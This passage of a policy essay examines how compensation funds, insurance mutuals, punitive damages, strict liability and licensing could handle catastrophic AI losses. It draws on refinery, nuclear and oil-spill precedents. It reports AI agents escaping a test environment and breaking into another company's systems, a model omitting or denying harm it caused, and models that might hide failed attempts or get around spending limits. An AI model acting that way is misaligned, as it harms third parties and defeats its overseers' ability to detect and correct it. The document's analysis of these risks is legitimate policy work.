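The test is too simple in at least two ways. First, k is usually smaller for large failures than for sore shoulders, because people investigate a $5 billion loss immediately. Even with k = 1, though, the fund couldn't pay for that loss. Second, the fund counts only the failures that victims report. If one victim in ten files a claim, 130 people are injured before the fund has 13 claims, and the lesson costs $26 million rather than $2.6 million. More people are injured while the developer works on a repair.

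The cost of compensation is also the wrong measure of how serious some harms are. A fund could probably afford to compensate 13 families after suicides linked to a chatbot, but no regulator should plan to wait for 13 deaths before looking for the cause.

### Losses with a heavy tail

In many kinds of disaster, a few events cause most of the damage. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m / x)^a. Here m is the smallest loss, and the exponent a determines how quickly larger losses become rare. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, with more very large losses.

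The largest fraction q of losses starts at m × q^(−1/a). The average of losses above any given point is a / (a − 1) times that point. Multiplying q by the average loss above its starting point, then dividing by the overall average, shows that the largest fraction q of losses makes up q^(1 − 1/a) of the total. For the largest 1%, that is 0.01^(1 − 1/a).

| Exponent a | How much rarer losses become when ten times larger | Average loss if the smallest is $10,000 | Share of all loss from the largest 1% |
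|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | $15,000 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | $30,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 13 times | $110,000 | 66% |
| 1 | 10 times | Infinite | No meaningful share |

A heavy tail makes a new fund look better funded than it is. In the row with an exponent of 1.1, losses above $10 million make up half of the average cost, but there is about a 61% chance that the first 1,000 claims will include none of them. A fund that set its levy from those claims would charge far too little, and firms would probably approve of its low costs until the first large loss.

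At an exponent of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite, so no levy can cover the losses in full. Real losses are finite, but the average then depends almost entirely on the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 0.8 and a smallest loss of $10,000, a fund that paid up to $1 billion per event would need about $460,000 per event on average. If it paid up to $1 trillion, it would need about $1.95 million. A cap makes it possible to calculate the levy, but victims of the largest failures would not be paid in full.

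Nobody has enough data to estimate the exponent for AI losses. In a 2010 study of cyber risks, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost in each data breach. That is a worrying precedent for software failures, although the money lost per stolen record varies.

### What a clean record can prove

If a developer's system has run for years without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how likely one still is. If a disaster has a chance p of happening in each use, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n uses without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

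For small harms, a record without failures becomes reassuring fairly quickly, which is why 300 clean test invoices were enough to suggest an error rate below 1%. For a failure that would cause $5 billion in harm, a million uses without one are still consistent with a rate of three in a million, or an average loss of $15,000 per use. To show that the average loss is below one cent per use, the developer would need about 1.5 trillion uses without a failure.

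Even those figures hold only if the uses are independent and alike, and they usually aren't. If an agent can cause a disaster only when it finds an unguarded connection to a power company, a million conversations about recipes give almost no evidence of what it would do there. A major update also changes the system, so the developer can't simply add the old model's record to the new one's.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A developer could support a lower estimate by showing that the system has no access to anything it could use to cause a large loss, but that evidence would come from the system's design rather than its past claims.

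### The injury rate at Texas City

Managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were too reassured by its good record on minor injuries. On 23 March 2005, workers restarted a 170-foot tower and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet, and the operators' screen showed about eight feet when the liquid stood at 158. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and a cloud of vapour caught fire, probably ignited by an idling truck. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports 15 deaths, 180 injuries and losses above $1.5 billion.

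Eight months earlier, the refinery had reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. According to one of BP's vice-presidents, the company's leaders considered intervening at Texas City but decided not to because the injury rate had improved. Annual leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and similar faults that can cause explosions. BP had improved personal safety and wrongly taken this as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel also warned that people can become complacent as time passes without a major accident.

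A compensation fund would have made a similar mistake if it had relied on claims. Fewer sprained ankles mean fewer claims, so an experience-rated levy would have fallen as the explosion approached. BP's bonuses had a similar weakness. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting overdue process safety work when it calculated bonuses. The share of this work finished on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for the work linked the fall to the change in bonuses. Federal safety inspectors also concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, which left them less time for plants at risk of an explosion.

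Texas City had relevant warnings before the explosion. The same vent stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and the refinery's owners had investigated at most two of those releases as safety incidents. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were, because other refineries have leaks and never explode. But the owners could have fixed the gauge and the stack without predicting when an explosion would happen.

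The refinery learned less than one might expect, even from the explosion. Within five months it had two more serious accidents in other units, one of which caused a reported $30 million in damage.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Safety managers have argued since 1931 about whether reducing minor accidents prevents serious ones. That year Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published his accident triangle. For every major injury, he counted about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

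Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two claims that people often treat as one: that minor and serious accidents occur in the proportions of a triangle, and that they have similar causes. They tested only the first, using records from more than 25,000 workplaces. Yorio (2018), in *The “Safety Triangle”*, explains that the study examined whether near misses and lesser injuries affect the number of later deaths at mines, and that it found the triangle useful but complicated. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports that European accident statistics also show a pyramid.

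Critics reject both the fixed ratio and the shared causes. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things ...*, a study of construction injuries, cites very strong evidence that the ratio varies and examines whether fatal accidents have causes of their own. In *Triangular fallacy*, Marriott argues that there are few if any causal links between minor and major accidents, and that work on minor ones therefore draws attention away from the dangers that kill people.

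The pyramid in the statistics is weak evidence for the second claim, because small losses outnumber large ones in any Pareto distribution, whatever causes them. Marriott's position also seems too strong, since a leak from a vent stack can have the same cause as an explosion there. The most reasonable reading is that small accidents indicate a risk of large ones when both share a mechanism, and that counting slips and leaks together makes that risk harder to see.

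Small AI claims can help predict a large failure that would happen through the same mechanism. The currency mix-up that cost the café owner $4,100 would make a corporation overpay an invoice for 4.8 billion kroner by about $4.1 billion, so a developer that repairs the fault after the small claim may prevent the large one. But a thousand such claims would provide almost no evidence about whether the model would help someone make a weapon. A fund should therefore group claims by mechanism and not treat a fall in the total as a sign that catastrophes have become less likely.

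### What near misses can show

Near misses are more useful than minor injuries for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because investigators can see which safeguards failed and which one worked. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards to stop an agent from breaking into other companies' systems: a sealed test environment, a monitoring program and the other companies' own security. Four times a year, the first two fail and the third stops the agent.

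Suppose a developer records four near misses in a year, in which a break-in attempt got past two safeguards and the third stopped it. If the third safeguard fails once in 100 such attempts, the developer should expect a serious break-in about once every 25 years. If all three safeguards share a weakness, the third might fail in half of such attempts, and the developer should expect two serious break-ins a year. The four near misses look the same in both cases, so someone has to test the third safeguard directly to tell them apart.

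People can also read a near miss as proof that the system works. Foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights before a strike fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003, and NASA had come to treat the strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

The incidents of summer 2026 were ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and Hugging Face stopped them. This proved that agents could get out and that at least one victim could defend itself, but left open whether a hospital with a smaller security team could have stopped them.

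Some failures may produce no visible near misses. In the reconstructed incidents described earlier, one model often omitted or denied the harm it had caused. If a more capable model hid its failed attempts well enough, its developer would see a clean record. A lack of reported near misses is therefore reassuring only if the developer has searched for them in a way the model couldn't easily evade.

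### The argument over trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People usually handle danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no second chance to apply the lesson. Societies would have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before experiencing any.

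The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can know in advance which of many imagined dangers are real. A society that forbids every trial until someone proves it safe loses the benefits of new technology, including new ways to make people safer, and gets less practice at coping with surprises. He preferred taking many small risks, finding the errors and recovering from them.

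Wildavsky was responding in part to the philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued that trial and error suits only cases where the first errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. Goodin thought nuclear power failed this test. His objection is still a good one, and most of the disagreement about AI is over whether AI passes the same test.

Some writers expect that weaker AI systems will mostly fail in smaller ways before stronger ones can do great harm. Joe Carlsmith discusses such "warning shots" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), but cautions that recognising a problem is different from solving it. Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to the expectation that smaller failures would come first. Several companies' models entered real organisations' systems, the damage was limited, and developers and legislators began to respond.

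The same events weaken another part of the case for trial and error. Developers hope to keep errors small by testing dangerous abilities in isolation, but these incidents happened during tests in which the isolation failed. OpenAI also did not recognise the error quickly, taking about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

Wildavsky is clearly right about a payment agent with a low spending limit. Banning it until someone proved that it would never confuse two currencies would cost more than the mistakes. But Bostrom is right about any system that could plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, even if the chance is small. Expecting small failures to come first doesn't settle the cases in between, because an early failure helps only if the later one would have the same cause and people have time to act on the warning.

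### Where the threshold lies

No single sum can define a catastrophic loss for every AI system. California's law counts property damage above $1 billion from one incident as catastrophic in certain cases, but a start-up with $30 million could pay at most 3% of that. Whether a system can cause losses above a given threshold depends on how people use it. The largest loss from one fault is roughly the loss per use multiplied by the number of uses before someone stops it.

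| Use of the payment agent | Largest loss per use | Uses before someone stops it | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One café | $4,100 | 1 | $4,100 |
| 200,000 small firms, fault found the next day | $4,100 | 200,000 | $820 million |
| The same firms, with a firm limit of $1,000 | $1,000 | 200,000 | $200 million |
| One corporation's treasury | $4.1 billion | 1 | $4.1 billion |

Under the $358 million limit calculated above, a fund could learn from the small firms' claims only if the agent had the lower spending limit. The corporation's treasury would need proof that the agent was safe before using it at all.

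The model matters as well, because the table applies only if the limits hold. A weak agent will stop at a $1,000 limit, but a more capable one might get around it by splitting a payment into parts or finding a flaw in the bank's software. An assistant that answers questions about biology has no spending limit, and the harm it could do depends on what information the model can provide and who is asking. So a developer may move an existing product across the threshold by giving it a stronger model, without changing anything the customer can see.

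A fund should reassess the largest plausible loss whenever a developer changes the model, its permissions or its number of users. It should compare that loss with its reserve and with the developer's assets. If the fund could pay but the developer couldn't, a risk-based levy can still give the developer a reason to be careful. If neither could pay, more claims won't help, and legislators would have to consider other arrangements, such as nuclear-style liability, punitive damages or mutual insurance. If the loss would be irreversible, the developer has to find the fault before it causes harm.

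## Arrangements for harms above the fund's limit

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of American nuclear power stations share the cost of one another's accidents, because a serious accident could bankrupt any of them. The act also limits what the industry has to pay. Several proposals for covering catastrophic AI losses start from the act.

### Nuclear power and the shared bill

A reactor's owner accepts all liability for radioactive damage to the public and, after a severe release, gives up most legal defences. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, owners contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor in the pool. The insurance and contributions together could provide about $16.3 billion, based on 95 reactors and a possible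 5% surcharge.

Suppose a nuclear accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurance covers the first $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion, divided among the reactors, comes to $100 million each. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that at most $24.7 million can be collected per reactor each year, so collecting the money would take just over four years, and some victims might have to wait.

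The first layer has worked well. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Congress would decide what to do about the other $42 billion or more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

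Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so victims are better off with compulsory insurance and a cap well above the company's own assets than with unlimited liability that nobody can enforce. This is a good defence of the insurance requirement, but the cap may still be a subsidy. If taxpayers or victims bear the losses above it, the price of nuclear electricity leaves out part of its cost.

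The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share of the second layer as everyone else. That weakens its incentive to be careful but gives every other owner a reason to watch it. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells this liability cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and bases premiums partly on what they find. The industry also has its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout cites a case in which the institute's warnings went unheeded, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

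Trout would make the developers of the most powerful AI models liable much as nuclear operators are, regardless of fault and up to a cap, with compulsory insurance. The rules would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also finds nuclear energy the closest parallel to AI among the industries it examines.

The parallel with Price-Anderson is weaker on sharing costs. Raising $9.5 billion costs each reactor $100 million, but it would cost each of five equal AI developers $1.9 billion. The developers might also all suffer the same failure at once if they trained their models in similar ways. And Price-Anderson has never been the only control on reactor safety, because nobody can run an American reactor without a federal licence.

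### Paying first and charging the polluter

The US oil spill fund can pay before anyone establishes who caused a spill. It pays for cleanup and certain losses that the polluter hasn't covered, but the law limits how much it can spend on any one spill. Its main income has been a tax on each barrel of oil, which was 9 cents when it expired on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) gives the fund's balance as $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024.

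The fund recovers very little of what it spends. The US Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions* puts recoveries at about $7 million to $14 million a year. In nearly half of spills, officials can't identify the source or a responsible party. In other cases, the polluter has no insurance, has abandoned the site, or caused costs above the legal limit on its liability.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that funds of this kind create the worst moral hazard and do nothing to reduce harm, because the tax is flat. That is too harsh on the oil spill fund, since polluters remain liable and the fund often covers cases where nobody else will pay. But the criticism would apply to an AI fund that relied on recovering its money later. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it, and an open-weight model running on a rented server could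 be even harder to trace.

An AI version would be most useful for paying victims while investigators look for the source. It would need its own limit per event, or one attack could use up the money for everyone else.

### A mutual insurer for the largest developers

Requiring AI companies to buy insurance could achieve very little if lawmakers wrote the rule badly. In one of two versions Trout compares, many developers and deployers must carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes where they could, base premiums on rough measures such as company size, and wait to learn more about the risks from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

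The version Trout prefers applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer that it didn't wholly own. An insurer with that much at stake would have reason to study in advance how a disaster might happen.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that they would charge premiums of 6% to 10% of the sum insured for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and that none would sell cover much above $500 million. By comparison, the premium for a nuclear site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.22%. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make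 the insurance industry provide joint cover if the developers refuse.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) develops the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. It argues that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without expert investigation of what went wrong. An earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), points to the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

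The few rivals who form the mutual could write easy standards for themselves and hard ones for newcomers. But each member pays when another causes a disaster, so a lax standard costs all of them money. That gives members a good reason to prevent a $2 billion loss, but a weaker one to prevent a loss so large that it would bankrupt the mutual anyway. Outsiders should therefore have votes on the mutual's standards, and a regulator should receive its incident reviews.

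Insurers may also misjudge a new danger completely. Trout finds that they have priced recognised but uncertain risks, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long shutdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. As a partial remedy, Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to estimate the cost of severe AI disasters, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

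Trout works in AI insurance and has written or co-written most of these proposals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

### Government as the last insurer

The government is likely to pay for losses above any mutual's limit, whether or not it has promised to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that it should promise this in advance. Private insurers and the industry would bear the first layers of loss, and the government could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums in return for covering the rest. International nuclear agreements have similar layers. Tran describes one with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the participating countries together.

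Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. If experts put the chance that a model will cause a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion. A safety measure that halved the chance would save the developer $500 million. Nuclear operators used to pay fees for government cover that depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so the fees gave them no reason to run it more carefully.

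Nobody knows how likely such harms are, and developers have a reason to understate the chance. Trout would survey independent experts as well as developers, and pay more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. If respondents predicted that 20% would choose a high estimate but 30% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. This can reward honest answers when most people expect others to be honest. The survey could exclude a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

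But an honest guess can still be badly wrong. The method also rewards knowledge that respondents share, and the experts might all overlook the same danger. A fee set this way would be better than none, as long as nobody treated it as proof that a model was safe enough to train.

Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction either. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax that gives developers a reason to reduce the danger and funds safety research.

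### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for uninsurable risks. If a system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. The total a developer expects to pay should then roughly match the harm it expects to cause, including harm so large that no court could collect the damages.

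Suppose a developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of breaking into another company and causing $50 million of damage. They also have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The average cost is $5 million a year for the break-ins and $100 million for the disaster. Because no court could collect the $1 trillion, it would charge for that risk when a break-in occurred:

punitive damages = average yearly cost of the disaster / chance of a break-in = $100 million / 0.1 = $1 billion

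The table shows what different precautions would save the developer. The yearly bill includes ordinary and punitive damages.

| Precaution | Chance of a break-in | Chance of a disaster | Punitive damages per break-in | Average yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $105m |
| Prevent half the break-ins only | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | $2bn | $102.5m |
| Halve both risks | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | $1bn | $52.5m |
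| Prevent all the break-ins only | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | No case to bring | $0 |

The last row shows the main weakness, which is that a developer could remove every warning without reducing the risk of disaster. In a discussion of *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected such warnings to be rare. Where warnings do occur, Weil thinks courts should give heavy weight to how closely the risk of disaster rises and falls with the particular harm. Punitive damages might then be large for a break-in by an escaped agent and close to zero for a payment in the wrong currency.

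Trout also objects that such damages might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, that juries' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. The constitutional problem is serious because the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 20 times those damages. A legislature could reduce the guesswork by publishing standard estimates, but it couldn't overrule the Court on due process.

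The scheme would also make it much more expensive for developers to admit near misses. A developer facing a $1 billion award would have a strong incentive to settle quietly or call a break-in a routine fault. The legislature could reduce the award for developers that reported promptly, but this would encourage reporting only if other people were likely to discover hidden incidents.

LawAI makes the best case for Weil's approach, arguing that developers have to face liability for the danger before a catastrophe happens if a judgment afterward would be unenforceable. A risk-based fee also charges developers for the danger in advance, but it depends less on juries and doesn't require a near miss.

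### A model law on strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill for US states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers couldn't argue that a model had acted on its own.

A harm would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be totaled over twelve months, and deaths and injuries can also be totaled across several models by the same developer. So 500 bleeding ulcers caused by bad drug advice might qualify, even if they happened separately in different cities. A compensation fund would be well placed to count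 them, since each patient's lawyer might know of only one.

The bill would make all the frontier developers that contributed to a model liable for the whole loss, and let them divide the cost among themselves. It would exempt unaffiliated deployers and users from this liability, and cancel contracts that make them cover a developer's costs. A developer that releases a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. That could discourage open releases, but the developer is the only party that can decide not to release the weights.

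In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) defends strict liability by comparing AI to blasting rock with dynamite, where some danger remains however careful people are. Courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm, so stolen data or a purely financial loss might not qualify without a new law. The model bill also excludes financial losses unless they involve property damage or critical infrastructure.

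The model bill doesn't require insurance. In the earlier example of a $5 billion accident, a strictly liable firm had a financial reason to pay for strict containment only if its assets exceeded $3.75 billion. The largest developers may well have that much, but smaller ones probably don't. Compulsory insurance would cover much of the shortfall.

### Rules that act before release

A licensing requirement can stop a dangerous system whether or not its developer could pay for the damage. The developer would need permission before training or using certain models, and a regulator could refuse until it saw enough evidence of safety. A lighter rule would require particular tests but allow release once the developer had completed them. A regulator with authority to stop deployment could act on what it learned after release.

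These powers work best together. A regulator that reviews a licence only once learns little about later versions of the model, and the power to stop a model is of little use if anyone can download it. The EU already has some of these powers under the AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask developers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them, and fine developers that refuse.

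Licensing can be worthwhile even if the required tests make mistakes, though the usual objection is that regulators would block useful systems without recognising the dangerous ones. Suppose 50 developers each apply to license a model, and one of the models is dangerous. The tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, but also wrongly delay 10% of the safe ones. About five safe models would be delayed, at a cost of $2 billion each, or about $10 billion in total. If the dangerous model would otherwise have a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the tests would prevent an average loss of $90 billion. They would be worth the delay as long as the chance of disaster was above about 1.1%.

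The same tests would cost far more than they are worth for a café's payment agent with a $1,000 limit. Licensing should therefore depend on the largest plausible loss, and apply to ordinary products only when a new model or permission increases that loss.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a rule that took effect at public release would have come too late. For models with dangerous abilities, a regulator would have to approve the test environment as well as the finished product, and be able to stop a test that was going wrong.

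Someone also has to check the results. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would be stricter than verifiers whom developers hire, because insurers pay when they are wrong. This is persuasive for losses an insurer can pay. For an irreversible loss, the insurer wouldn't survive to pay either, so a public authority should run the decisive tests or choose who does.

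Developers have begun to propose rules themselves. Anthropic presented a draft bill on AI safety and security to US lawmakers, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies agree to limits on developing increasingly powerful models, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (do Rosario, 2026). Such an agreement would bind only the companies that joined, which is a good reason to put the limits in law.

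### Making society harder to damage

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

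This view deserves considerable weight for losses in the billions. Hugging Face's own security staff stopped OpenAI's agents, and the same defences would have helped against a criminal group or a foreign model that no American licence covered. A hospital that can work on paper for a week loses less in any cyberattack, regardless of who built the software used in the attack.

Resilience is hard to fund because a hospital that improves its security also protects patients, suppliers and other hospitals, who don't pay for the work. Developer levies or training fees could cover part of the cost. But even very good defences take years to build and may not be enough against an irreversible loss, so the most dangerous systems still need controls.

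### Which body handles which loss

A layered design would give each loss to the body that can best pay for it or prevent it. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Loss | Who handles it | Who pays | What happens beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 spent without permission | The deployer, with appeals to the compensation fund | The deployer | The agent has a spending limit and keeps a log |
| A death | The compensation fund and its investigators | The industry levy, with part charged to the responsible firm | Developers test models against earlier failures |
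| $10 billion | The developers' mutual, with government loans if needed | Insurance first, then all members | The mutual inspects members and the public sector strengthens its defences |
| An event nobody can recover from | A licensing regulator | Nobody could pay in full | The regulator can refuse or stop training, testing and deployment |

For the $10 billion loss, the mutual could pay the first $2 billion from its insurance and collect the other $8 billion from its members. Five equal members would owe $1.6 billion each, or $400 million a year for four years. The government would lend the money at once so that victims didn't have to wait. It would also set in advance the rules for any loss above the industry's cap. Membership would be a condition of the licence. If nobody could identify the model responsible, the government would pay first and recover what it could later, as the oil spill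 fund does.

Near misses should go to the body responsible for the loss that could have followed. The deployer would normally handle the $31 egg purchase and send the log to the fund. If the fund's investigators found that the agent had bypassed a safeguard that a corporation's treasury also relied on, they would send the case to the mutual. A case of an agent escaping a test environment would go straight to the licensing regulator, even if the agent had done no damage.

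When the regulator or the mutual confirmed a fault, it would also have to send every affected developer a test for it and tell the fund what to look for in earlier claims. The mutual's members would have a reason to keep near misses from a regulator that could halt their products, so the fund and the mutual should send urgent cases to the regulator within 24 hours, without asking the developer's permission.
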